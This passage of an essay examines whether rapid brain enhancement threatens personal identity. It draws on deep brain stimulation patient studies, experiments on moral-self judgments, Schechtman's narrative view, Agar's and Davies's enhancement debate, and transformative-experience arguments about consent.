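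A stroke patient's case is much simpler for identity than the one Hébert ultimately has in mind. The stroke has already destroyed whatever the tissue held, so the graft cannot erase any of it. Hébert expects the young tissue to help such a patient relearn lost abilities, such as moving her hand, much as a child learns them. Even complete success would show only that an adult brain can use new tissue, not whether old memories can move into it.

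ARPA-H has since extended the research to other regions. *ARPA-H's BRAINS Initiative to Advance Functional Brain Tissue Repair*, a consultancy's guide for applicants by Apadula and Shuman, describes an 18-month scheme that covers every part of the brain except the neocortex. Teams working on surgery must show that a graft in an adult animal develops a blood supply within 48 hours and survives for at least 21 days, whereas Hébert's full treatment would need grafts that last for decades.

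### Feeling like someone else after brain stimulation

The tumour and graft cases concern patients' abilities, but patients can also say whether they still feel like themselves. Much of the discussion of this concerns deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which doctors implant electrodes that send electrical pulses to a region of the brain. Doctors use DBS mainly for Parkinson's disease, which gradually impairs movement. Someone who has been getting stiffer and slower for a decade may move far more easily soon after doctors switch on the current.

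In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients before DBS surgery and again 18 to 24 months afterwards. The treatment worked well by the usual medical standards, improving patients' movement and quality of life without significantly changing their cognitive abilities. Yet 19 of the 29 described feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Of the 24 patients in couples, 17 had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 who had worked before surgery returned to work.

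Anyone would agree that the 19 patients were still the same people. They remembered their earlier lives well enough to notice the difference. Their narrative identity had changed, and in some cases perhaps so had what they cared about.

The interviews cannot show whether the speed of the improvement caused the patients' difficulties, because Schüpbach's team had no comparison group of patients who improved slowly. Sudden improvement could be disruptive in itself. A man who has organised his marriage and his days around an illness for ten years no longer needs a carer, and neither spouse knows what to do next. But the current may also affect mood and impulses directly, doctors usually reduce the patient's drugs after surgery, and the disease keeps progressing. Many patients were also still having difficulties at the second interview, after up to two years, which is harder to explain if they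 only needed time to adjust.

Twelve years later, Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen questioned how much anyone knew about such changes. For *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018), they searched more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of ethicists discussing the effects of DBS on personality and the self, but few first-hand studies of patients and many single-case reports. They thought ethicists had built a speculative bubble on this evidence. They did not conclude that DBS leaves the self unchanged, and they called for more research and better ways to measure changes in it.

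Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that claims about personality change from brain stimulation had been exaggerated but should not be dismissed. They agreed that ethical claims should match the evidence, and argued that different kinds of study are useful for detecting different kinds of change. Group averages can hide changes in individuals. If stimulation made five patients reckless and five others apathetic, the group's mean score for impulsiveness might not move, even though all ten had changed in ways their families would notice.

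Studies that follow patients from before surgery have more mixed results than Schüpbach's. When Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2015) interviewed 27 people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers before and after DBS, about a fifth of the patients reported a change of personality, compared with more than two-fifths of the caregivers. Either the caregivers saw changes that the patients could not, or they were describing changes in the relationship. Cassandra Thomson and colleagues (2020) also interviewed couples before and after surgery. Some people felt that Parkinson's disease had slowly taken away the person they knew, and that the faster change from DBS had undone some of that harm by bringing him back.

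### The woman who lost her implant

Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook describe a much stronger attachment to a device in *How I Became Myself After Merging With a Computer* (2023). A woman with severe epilepsy joined the first human trial of an implant that monitored her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. The warnings let her take precautions and do things she had been afraid to do. Over time, she came to feel that she and the device were one, and that with it she had become herself.

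The company behind the device ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implant although she wanted to keep it. In interviews over six years, she described a lasting sense of loss, as though she had lost part of herself. Gilbert and his colleagues believed hers was the first reported case of a lasting break in a person's sense of agency after a brain-computer interface was removed.

The implant only recorded and gave warnings. It sent no current into her brain, so she changed because of what she could now know and do. Measuring pace by the amount of tissue doctors altered would miss almost all of that change. She adapted to the device gradually but lost it in one operation. Adapting gradually did not protect her from the sudden loss, and may have made it worse by giving her time to build a life around the warnings.

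This is one person's account, and the return of unpredictable seizures would distress anyone, whether or not it changed their sense of self. Still, a healthy customer could end up in the same position if she came to rely on an enhancement that its maker could withdraw. A limit on how fast a clinic may enhance someone would not protect her unless it also applied to how fast the clinic or its creditors could take the enhancement away.

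### From patients to healthy volunteers

Patients often judge a treatment by comparing it with their illness. A patient whose wife says he is back has an earlier, healthier self to return to, which makes even a rapid change easier to understand. A healthy woman who becomes a mathematical genius in a week has no such earlier self. She also has more to lose, since a side effect that someone with severe Parkinson's disease would gladly accept could leave her worse off.

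The tumour evidence is also limited because it concerns how well brains keep existing abilities as they lose tissue, whereas enhancement would add new ones. In Keidel and colleagues' account, areas already tuned to one job have little room to take on another, so a demanding new ability might compete with old ones for the same tissue. Gradual training might allow them to share it, but the glioma evidence can't show whether it would.

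Deep brain stimulation offers a more practical way to study speed, because doctors can adjust the current. They could randomly assign patients who already need the treatment to reach the same final setting within days or over several months. Two years later, interviewers who did not know each patient's schedule could ask patients and their families about memories, values and whether the patient still felt like the same person. The slower group would have to wait longer for full relief, so the schedules could not differ very much. The trial could show whether a slower change leaves people feeling less estranged from themselves, but not whether they were numerically the same people.

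## Which changes do people judge to make someone a different person?

After deep brain stimulation, caregivers reported a change of personality about twice as often as patients did, so whether someone seems to be the same person evidently depends partly on who is judging. In psychologists' experiments, changes in moral character usually affect these judgements most, well ahead of changes in memory, on which Locke based his theory of personal identity.

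### Moral character and memory

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) reported five online studies of American adults. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash. Depending on the version, he comes through unchanged or loses his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories or his moral conscience. Participants rated the claim that the transplant recipient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

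Even when Jim lost his whole conscience, the average rating was 4.8 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so people were only slightly inclined to deny that he was still Jim. Crutchfield relied on findings like these to argue that replacing a woman's moral traits would kill her, but an average so close to the midpoint is weak support for a claim about death.

In another of the five studies, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person taking it. In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much each change in him altered his "true self". *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017) asked 292 people about themselves instead. About a third of them imagined each of 40 characteristics changing in an unspecified way, and rated how much they would stop being themselves.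 All three scales ran from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater disruption.

| What changes | A pill removes it | A friend has changed after 40 years | It changes in oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 | 48 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 36 | 26 |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | not rated | 38 | not rated |
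| Perception | 38 | 30 | not rated |

People judge that losing some memories changes a person more than losing others. In the pill study, losing memories of commuting to work scored 22, while losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19, compared with 69 for loved ones. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to judgments of identity mainly because they support relationships. By that standard, the summer with a grandmother that Hébert's procedure might erase would matter far more than most memories.

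A similar ranking affects which enhancements people would accept. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits that people ranked. They ranked reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental, mathematical ability fifth from the bottom, and empathy and kindness at the top. People might therefore be more willing to enhance their mathematical ability than their kindness.

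This reluctance depended on wording. When advertisements said a drug would enable the fundamental self rather than enhance it, people became more interested in changing fundamental traits, and the gap between fundamental and other traits disappeared. A clinic could use the same wording to make customers less cautious without changing the procedure.

### Relatives of people with dementia

People's judgments about an imaginary pill may not predict how they react when someone they love changes. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) therefore surveyed 248 relatives of people with degenerative diseases, most of them spouses. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour; 114 had Alzheimer's disease; and 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement. The relatives answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger and whether he or she was still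 the same person underneath.

Frontotemporal dementia disrupted perceived identity most and ALS least, a very large difference of 1.54 standard deviations. Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's differed by a more moderate 0.45 standard deviations. The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so general severity does not explain the differences.

A statistical model then estimated how much each symptom contributed to perceived identity change. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor. A rise of one standard deviation in moral change went with a rise of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure for language problems was 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. The more a patient's identity seemed to have changed, the more the relationship had deteriorated.

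These results come from volunteers in online support groups, and the same relative rated both the patient's character and identity. A wife who already felt her husband had become a stranger might therefore have judged his honesty and kindness more harshly. Still, the survey shows the ranking from the imaginary cases also appears among people who have watched a real person change.

### Improvement and decline

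In most of these cases, the person gets worse. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) tested whether getting better has the same effect. Phineas Gage was a railway worker who survived an iron bar going through his skull in 1848. His friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". Tobia gave 140 people a simplified story in which the accident turned Phineas either from kind to cruel or from cruel to kind. They then rated on a seven-point scale whether they agreed more with Art, who thinks Phineas has changed but is the same person, or with Bart, who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists.

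The average rating was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a modest difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Both averages were on the "same person" side of the midpoint, so people mostly thought he had survived either way.

Tobia repeated the test with Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who resolves to give his estates to the peasants and makes his wife promise to hold him to it. Another 140 people were more inclined to call the older man a different person if he had lost his socialist ideals (3.63) than if he had acquired them (2.85). Treating the loss as decline and the gain as improvement assumes that the participants thought the land should go to the peasants. Someone who thought the opposite might have considered the loss an improvement and the gain a decline.

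Molouki and Bartels found the same asymmetry when people judged their own futures. Imagined improvements scored 27 on average, compared with 50 for changes for the worse and 44 for unspecified changes.

One explanation is that people believe everyone has a good "true self". The replication project *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* describes Newman, Bloom and Knobe's (2014) original finding that people see morally positive changes in someone as more reflective of who that person truly is. A cruel man who turns kind would then seem to have become more himself. Tobia finds a similar pattern in responses to the novel *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes Charlie, a mentally disabled man, highly intelligent until the effect wears off. One commentator sees Charlie's real identity emerging as his intelligence grows, and another sees a kind of death when it fades, although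 Charlie ends up much as he began.

Molouki and Bartels doubt that a belief in a good essence is needed to explain their results, because expectations also made a large difference. They asked 299 people to choose traits they expected to improve, stay the same or get worse. A decline scored 72 if people had expected the trait to stay the same, but 39 if they had expected it to get worse. Desires mattered too. Among 310 people who chose a trait they wanted to improve, the average score was 15 if it improved and 33 if it stayed the same. People seem to compare each change with the course they expect and want their lives to take, so failing to change can also make them feel less like themselves.

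Moral improvement can still seem disruptive to identity. In the study of the old friend, becoming honest or generous scored 61, and becoming selfish scored 63. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that moral changes, whether for better or worse, disrupted judged identity more than memory loss did.

### The missing experiment on speed

A brief search found no experiment that varied the speed of a change while keeping the total change fixed. The closest evidence is the survey of relatives, whose statistical model included both how much the patient had changed and how long they had been ill (eight years on average). For the same amount of change, a longer illness means a slower average pace. Illness duration had no measurable effect on perceived identity, which is weak evidence that relatives respond to how much someone has changed and not to how quickly. But all three diseases usually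 develop over years, so the survey provides little evidence about overnight changes.

Moral changes scored 61 for the pill, which presumably works at once, and 62 for the old friend, who had 40 years to change. This is another hint about the effect of speed, but the questions and lists of traits differed too much for a proper test. Molouki and Bartels did not give most participants a time period, though they saw a similar pattern when they asked 67 people to imagine changes over one year.

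Researchers could easily test the effect of speed directly by telling readers that Phineas turned from kind to cruel in a day, a year or twenty years, and describing him identically at the end. They would need to keep the cause the same, because readers might otherwise assume that a slow change came from experience and a fast one from brain damage. Molouki and Bartels's results give some reason to expect speed to matter, since few people expect their character to change overnight. But if fast changes are disruptive because they are surprising, preparing someone for a change might help as much as slowing it down.

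### What the answers measure

Someone who calls the cruel Phineas "a different person" may mean that the original man has ceased to exist, or only that he is now very unlike his old self. *One—But Not the Same* argues that anyone who uses a single "he" for a man before and after a change has described him as numerically one person. Ratings of how much someone has changed are also a poor measure of numerical identity, because numerical identity does not come in degrees.

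Tobia tried to remove the ambiguity by having Bart state that the original man no longer exists, but he allows that people who sided with Bart may still have been exaggerating, like someone who says "I am not myself today". He argues that if the direction of a change is irrelevant to survival, its influence on people's intuitions is a reason to distrust those intuitions as evidence about survival. That seems the better reading, since it would be strange if a brain injury were less likely to end a man's existence because it made him kinder.

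Urminsky and Bartels suggest that people are judging a quality the researchers call personal continuity, rather than numerical identity or similarity. Personal continuity comes in degrees, and adding up the features a person keeps does not capture it.

Some evidence suggests that relationships shape these judgements. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that changes in widely shared moral beliefs affect judged identity more than changes in controversial ones, partly because people expect changes in shared beliefs to damage relationships more. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people with more psychopathic traits give morality less weight, or no extra weight. Participants may therefore be partly reporting what they value in other people.

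The belief in a good true self may also be part of a wider habit of thought. Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* notes that people see many non-human things as essentially good too. If the belief does come from this wider habit, the asymmetry between improvement and decline is unlikely to reveal anything special about how someone remains the same person.

People get little practice in separating survival from self-concept, because a person's body, memories and character usually stay together. When people ask "Is he still the same person?", they normally want to know whether his wife can trust him or whether he still cares about his friends. At a school reunion, nobody seriously wonders whether a classmate has died and been replaced.

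People's answers can differ considerably when researchers ask about practical matters. UC Santa Barbara's *When brain leaves body does identity move* describes a study of whether a person's obligations would follow their brain into a new body. Lawyers, accountants and bankers were even more likely than laypeople to think that obligations stay with the original body. Protzko, one of the researchers, thinks the professionals' views matter partly because science may move towards uploading. If their view were applied to uploading, a woman's debts might stay with the body she left.

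### Should the rules follow these judgements?

Letting people's rights depend on whether others judge them to be the same person would be risky, because someone could lose some control over their own records for becoming less likeable. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* describes an experiment about a man called John, who has given researchers personal data that only he may ask them to destroy. Brain surgery then changes his character, and he asks them to destroy it. On a scale where lower scores meant more support for his request, the average was 2.77 if he had turned from cruel to kind and 3.80 if he had turned from kind to cruel.

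Advance directives raise a similar problem. In them, people state how doctors should treat them if they later lose the ability to decide. One could argue that a directive no longer applies if dementia turns the person who wrote it into a different person. The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* records the objection that directives would then never apply, because they are meant for people who are no longer themselves.

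These judgements should therefore not settle who is alive, who owns a house or whose instructions count. They are better evidence of what people fear losing and what their families may find hard to live with. For example, a clinic would have good reason to warn a woman, before removing her need to outdo her friends, that those friends might feel they had lost her, even if she felt more like herself.

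A single speed limit for all traits would work badly if regulators wanted to limit how different a person seemed to others. In the study of the old friend, becoming more honest scored 61, while remembering experiences more vividly scored 38 and becoming better at multitasking scored 32. Changes to moral traits would therefore need a stricter limit than gains in memory or skill. A small moral change might seem more threatening than a large gain in memory, but these experiments did not test that. Participants rated changes in whole traits without being told how large each change was.

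People's judgements about themselves support a more lenient rule for improvements. Molouki and Bartels found that improvements did relatively little to disrupt people's sense of being the same person, whichever kind of trait changed. A woman might therefore see losing her rivalry as a minor improvement, while her closest friend saw a serious change in her. Regulators who allowed faster changes for the better would also have to decide which values were better, and the nobleman's heirs and his peasants would probably disagree about that.

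## Can a person's life story absorb rapid enhancement?

A woman whose friends find her changed after an enhancement also has to make sense of the change herself. Within a month she might find her job dull and her oldest friend slow, and she would need to connect this with her earlier life. In an influential account of how people make such connections, the American philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that each of us becomes a particular person by living with an ongoing story of our own life. If she is right, the speed of enhancement matters because people may need time to fit a change into their story.

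### What the story has to do

Schechtman set out this view in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). Pugh (2020) explains in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that Schechtman separates numerical identity, or being the same individual, from the question of which beliefs, values and desires make someone the person she is. Her answer to that question is the story a person uses to make sense of herself. Metapsychology's review of the book, also titled *The Constitution of Selves*, lists four things that people expect identity to explain: survival, moral responsibility, concern for one's own future, and compensation, which makes up for a loss only if it goes to the person who suffered it. Schechtman argues that numerical identity has little bearing on any of them.

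She also thinks Parfit's chain of psychological connections has no shape. In niin & näin's interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she points out that every link in the chain counts in the same way and that the chain could go on forever. A life, by contrast, has phases and turning points, and later events can change what earlier ones mean. For example, a woman's stop for coffee on the way to work seems trivial until she marries the man she met there.

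Schechtman thinks a person's life story works in the background, mostly without being put into words, and need not resemble a novel. Because of it, someone who sits down at her desk already knows what she is working on and why it matters to her. The story also lets her take up the points of view of her past and future selves alongside her present one. After an enhancement, the woman would need to see the decision from the point of view of the self who made it.

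Pugh describes two limits that Schechtman places on these stories. Under the articulation constraint, a person must be able to explain why she has adopted her story. A woman who left her husband after an enhancement and could say nothing about why would fall short of this. Under the reality constraint, the story must fit the basic facts about people and the world. The woman would fall short here if she insisted that she had never loved her husband when her letters showed that she had. Schechtman allows for some misremembering and for disagreement about what the facts mean.

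The reality constraint can be hard to apply. *Losing Meaning* notes that some patients insist deep brain stimulation (DBS) has not changed them, although their families say it has, and that under some narrative theories these patients would violate the constraint. But families can be wrong too. In *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, Plantikow (2008) objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and so wrongly excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood.

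A person can survive the breakdown of her life story. Schechtman told the interviewer Richard Marshall that she no longer thinks the narrative view can explain a person's literal survival. She now ties survival to a "person life", which continues as long as there is one individual for others to care about and deal with. An infant has such a life before she can tell any story, and a man with severe dementia keeps his after he has lost the ability. The story supports a person's ability to answer for her past and plan for her future, and that ability comes in degrees. An enhancement that wrecked a woman's story would leave her alive but might take away much of what she values in being alive.

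### Making sense of a sudden break

A life story can absorb sudden change, and many religious converts have an unusually clear story to tell. In the New Testament, Paul is on his way to Damascus to arrest Christians when a vision stops him, and he becomes one of them. In his letters he brings up his persecution of the church as evidence of God's grace. An atheist will doubt the vision, but Paul can explain his story and does not hide who he was.

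In *Stories and Selves*, Elisabeth Camp writes that an event in a story gets its meaning from what it contributes to the ending. A person can therefore make sense of a break in their life story long after it happens, but nobody can tell on the day of an operation what part it will play in the patient's life.

Conversion may take longer than it seems to. *Forms of Life and Ontological Conversion* treats it as a passage from one form of life to another, where a form of life is a series of actions that follow from the same principle. Someone whose pattern of behaviour stays the same has not converted. A new pattern takes time to establish, even if it begins with a vision that lasts only a minute. By his own account, Paul waited three years before he went to Jerusalem to meet Peter.

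Enhancement differs from conversion in what causes the change. Converts can usually say what they came to believe and why it moved them. *Memory-Modulation* reports Schechtman's concern that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes people through its direct effect on the brain rather than through anything they have seen, learned or thought about. She has also discussed early trials of DBS for depression, in which some patients' moods changed during surgery. She thought such changes could seem to break off one story and begin another, partly because they were sudden, but also because they came straight from the current and altered the patient's whole experience of the world. A woman who chose to be enhanced could explain that choice, but if she then stopped loving the sea, she could name the operation as the cause without having a reason of her own for the change.

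Interviews with patients suggest that people can absorb a very fast change into their life story, but that doing so takes much longer than the change itself. In *Becoming more oneself?*, Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had received deep brain stimulation (DBS) for obsessive-compulsive disorder between six months and seven and a half years earlier. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. A man the researchers call Adrian changed completely within minutes of the current being switched on. He calls himself "Adrian-1" before the change and "Adrian-2" after it, and his taste in music shifted from the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. Over the following years he came to believe he was becoming the man he would have been if he had not fallen ill at 13, and he noticed some of his father's habits in himself. His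 wife, who finds him tactless with strangers, feels that he is not the man she married.

Another patient, Peter, had to adjust even though the treatment took a very long time to work. He says that he has not changed as a person, but his spontaneous reactions surprise him and he still has to get used to himself. Nine people with Parkinson's disease, interviewed repeatedly over the year after DBS, described a similar process of feeling relief at first, then learning to live with changed bodies and relationships, and finally reaching some acceptance.

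These groups are small, and de Haan's team deliberately sought varied experiences, sometimes on the advice of therapists who knew which patients expressed themselves well, so the proportions may not hold for patients in general. Adrian could also draw on his boyhood before he became ill, an option a healthy customer would not have.

The time between changes may therefore matter more than the speed of any one of them. A woman who has one sudden enhancement and no others for ten years has time to find out what she now wants, see how her marriage fares and work out what the operation meant. If she had a smaller enhancement every month for those ten years, each would arrive before she had made sense of the one before. Similarly, a man could explain a single religious conversion more easily than a new one every month, even if he was sincere each time.

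### Why a better mind might neglect its past

Agar thinks a person's link with her past could also weaken because her earlier life would no longer interest her. He makes the argument in his book *Truly Human Enhancement*, and John Danaher sets it out in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Agar claims only that radical enhancement might destroy identity and that people would be wise to avoid the risk. He applies this both to numerical identity and to whatever makes continued existence worth having.

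The argument starts with autobiographical memory, the memory of events in one's own life, which Agar considers central to identity. The brain stores these events as outlines rather than recordings, and a person fills them in with what she knows, can do and cares about when she remembers them. When Danaher remembers a morning bicycle ride, for example, he may draw on his knowledge of how to ride and his continuing interest in keeping fit. A person who loses such knowledge, skills or interests can lose the memory even though the outline survives. Agar suggests that this happened to Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his final years that he had been president.

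Radical enhancement would also change what a person uses to remember her past, including her sense of what is important. Danaher is proud of his 120-kilometre ride, but after radical enhancement he might find it as unremarkable as a walk in the park, and people remember few such walks. Agar's own example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who comes from a society with sixteenth-century technology. After she gains the ability to sense radio waves, operate machines by thought and switch off pain, she cares less and less about who she used to be.

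An enhanced woman could probably look up anything in her past, because recordings would survive. Agar worries that she would not want to. People already care more about their future than their past, and he expects enhanced people to do the same. As she stopped going over her old memories, her tie to her earlier life would weaken.

Danaher compares a mother considering enhancement to someone deciding whether to start smoking. A person who values her health cannot rely on the smoker she would become to value it as much, so she has to protect it before she starts. Similarly, the mother could not rely on her enhanced self to keep alive the memory of her children's early years.

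The Reagan example is weaker than it looks, because he lost abilities and the enhanced woman would gain them. A mind that could absorb a book at a glance might keep its dull memories with almost no effort. She might more plausibly lose interest in them, but someone can be bored by a memory and still have it. Parfit would therefore count her memory links as intact, even if they had little place in her story.

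If Agar is right, the damage would appear late. A person's memories would be as fresh the day after a sudden enhancement as the day before, and would fade only over years of not returning to them, so a check after a month might find nothing wrong. A slower enhancement could let the person revisit the same memories each time their interests changed, and so keep more of them in use, though this is a guess.

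### Doubts about the loss

Danaher raises several objections in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. One is that the transition could be gradual, which Agar answered with the example of dementia. Danaher supports this suggestion by pointing out that every adult developed in stages from an infant, and every infant from a zygote.

Danaher also considers children whose parents enhance them genetically before birth. These children would have no unenhanced life to forget. Agar concedes the point about children born into a posthuman society, but thinks parents may reasonably prefer human children if they fear that posthuman ones would look down on them. In that case, enhancement would break the tie between parent and child without leaving a gap in anyone's life story.

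Danaher also objects that Agar compares radical enhancement with a satisfying human life, when for some people the alternative is death. Agar accepts large risks in that case. Agar also worries that newcomers would have no experienced posthumans to guide them, as parents guide children. Danaher replies that the first volunteers would soon fill that role. They could pass on ways of making sense of the change, much as established believers do for converts, but they would have had no such guidance themselves.

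Ben Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (2016), takes Agar's worry more seriously but finds his predictions too pessimistic. Agar expects that an enhanced woman would find the interests she shares with her husband too simple, and that even a couple who enhanced together would grow apart. Davies sees no good reason for the second prediction. If both partners love Bach and outgrow him, they will probably move on to more complex music rather than give up music. An unequally enhanced couple could still enjoy food, sex, travel and conversation. Davies admits that the gap after radical enhancement would be wider than any that couples face now. He concludes that people who value their relationships have a reason to be cautious, but that a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

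Davies also says that a sudden gain in ability might change someone's preferences only slowly, as she got used to it. One advantage of gradual change is that two partners can influence how each other develops. But Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics and drift by small steps into a marriage of convenience. By the end they regret nothing and think their early love was naive. Davies believes that if they had foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

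The couple could pass both of Schechtman's tests, since they can explain how they changed without denying any facts. But they have lost what they once valued most. Time can help people fit a change into a coherent story without preserving what they cared about, so a coherent story afterwards is poor evidence that the change was worth making.

Agar also worries that enhancement might never stop and that people would never reach a settled period of life. Davies compares this to an endless beach that gets slightly better the further one walks. Some people might walk for ever, but most would eventually settle on a good enough spot. The stopping point would be arbitrary, but it would give them the stability they wanted.

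### Letting a machine keep the story

Turner and Schneider discuss one response to fading memories: lifelogs, devices that record a person's experiences from her own point of view. SenseCam, for example, is a small camera worn around the neck that takes a picture at intervals or when its surroundings change. Turner and Schneider ask whether lifelogs would help under two psychological theories of identity. The continuity theory requires links such as memories, while the narrative theory also requires a story that holds them together. They treat the narrative theory as a theory of numerical identity, which Schechtman no longer does.

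Turner and Schneider think lifelogs can help on the continuity theory, because they bring back memories that a person would otherwise have lost. Someone with Alzheimer's disease might keep more of her connections to her past this way. Turner and Schneider also suggest that a photograph may bring a person closer to her past than biological memory does. They borrow this idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who argued that people literally see their dead ancestors in photographs.

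Turner and Schneider are less sure that lifelogs help under the narrative theory. If software arranges the pictures into a story, the person does less of the interpreting herself, and the result may be closer to a biography than an autobiography. They leave the question open, because it may be enough that she can give an account of her life, whoever drafted it. Schechtman's articulation constraint also suggests that a person who could explain why she accepted the software's version might make it her own. She would still have reason to ask who wrote the software, since a clinic that had sold her the enhancement would want the story to present it as a happy turning point.

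A lifelog does not solve Agar's problem, because a woman with no interest in her old life would not look at the pictures. A brain chip might help more, by bringing memories to mind without her looking for them. Turner and Schneider think chips might preserve memories and personality, and possibly the structure of her story. But they warn that a chip could tempt people to live in the past if it brought back far more memories, which is the opposite of what Agar fears.

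### Spreading the change over generations

In 2023, a philosopher who found Agar's arguments compelling proposed a way round them called weak transhumanism. It aims at radical enhancement through a long series of moderate ones, with each generation starting from the level that the last one reached. Agar's warnings, on this view, apply to adults who go through a radical change themselves, and nobody would have to. The proposal has three conditions:

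1. The effects of any new enhancement must be moderate compared with the person's own baseline.
2. Doctors measure that baseline from the age of two onwards.
3. Some enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood, so that the person never experiences a radical change from her baseline.

The age of two makes sense because most people remember nothing from before their third birthday, and a child that young has only a rudimentary sense of self. She has no life story or adult values to lose. However, an ordinary two-year-old becomes vastly more capable without enhancement, so the baseline presumably has to be a forecast of the adult she would otherwise become. That would be much harder to measure than her present abilities.

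Suppose each generation raises some ability by 20%. After ten generations, or about 300 years, that ability would be roughly six times its original level. A child of the tenth generation would receive the first nine increases before birth or in infancy and grow up thinking of them as normal, so she would notice only the last 20%. Adults alive at the start would get only one 20% increase.

The scheme protects identity mainly by dividing the change among different people. It does not show that one person could absorb all of it, even slowly. An adult who took all ten steps herself would end up about six times above her own baseline, which the first condition forbids whether she takes ten years or two hundred. The condition therefore limits the total change in one life, and it is stricter than the gradual transition Danaher has in mind. The proposal acknowledges that this would disappoint most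 transhumanists, since they hope to become posthuman themselves. It also gives most of the enhancement to people too young to consent to it.

The long gaps between steps would let each generation study the effects and decide whether to continue. If the only next step scientists could find were a radical one, people would have to stop. Later generations might still lose the ability to relate to their unenhanced ancestors. Under the proposal, this would count as a loss to humanity, but one people had chosen in pursuit of something better.

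The one exception would be someone whose community had refused enhancement for generations, as the Amish avoid much modern technology, and who wanted to join the enhanced majority. She could ask for the whole change at once. Doctors would first assess her physical and mental health and take her through a full consent process, as some countries do with voluntary euthanasia, because she might be choosing to end her life as the person she had been.

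## Can someone consent to a change they cannot imagine in advance?

Asking someone to consent to radical enhancement assumes that she can understand what she is agreeing to. Doctors can tell a patient how long the operation takes and how often it causes infections, but not how it feels to reason far better than any living mathematician, or what she will care about afterwards. Some philosophers think this ignorance can undermine consent even when the patient is competent, unhurried and told everything her doctors know.

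### What a patient has to understand

In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) lists five components of informed consent. The patient must be competent to decide, the doctor must disclose the relevant facts, the patient must understand them, nobody may force her choice, and she must agree.

Of these requirements, understanding is the hardest to meet for enhancement. A patient needs to know only the facts that are material to her choice, such as a risk of infertility but not the width of a needle. Medicine sets a higher standard than ordinary life, where someone who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has validly agreed to pay for it. Doctors owe patients more because they know far more than their patients and ask them to give up important protections.

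According to Jacobs, informed consent serves two purposes. It authorises a doctor to do something that would otherwise be an assault, and it helps the patient choose a treatment that fits her values. Consent fails to serve the second purpose if, for example, a Jehovah's Witness agrees to an operation without realising that it involves a blood transfusion.

### Dracula's offer

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we cannot use our values in the usual way to decide whether to have some experiences. These transformative experiences teach a person something she could not have known beforehand and also change what she values. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) gives the example of a one-time offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. His followers tell you they love their new lives. A friend who has already changed is sure you will be happy too, but says you have to become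 a vampire to understand why. You also have reason to doubt their testimony, since the bite may have changed what they want.

Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out the reasoning behind the example, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good and how likely each possible outcome is, then picks the option with the highest expected value.
2. In a personal choice like this one, much of an outcome's value depends on what it would be like to live it.
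3. She can judge what it would be like only by imagining it from the inside, which she cannot do for a kind of experience she has never had.
4. The experience may also change her preferences, so she does not know which preferences to judge it by.
5. She therefore cannot give the outcome a value or compare it with staying as she is.

The argument is about what someone can knowingly choose, and it does not depend on any theory of survival. Paul says that, strictly speaking, the vampire is the same person as the human who accepted the offer.

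It also affects the clinic's three offers differently. Becoming a mathematical genius would be the most like becoming a vampire. Losing the need to outdo her friends would be easier for the woman to imagine, because she has probably had afternoons when she didn't feel it. On some theories, a transfer to a computer would kill her, but if it left her experience exactly as it was, she would learn nothing new about what life is like, so the change would not count as transformative.

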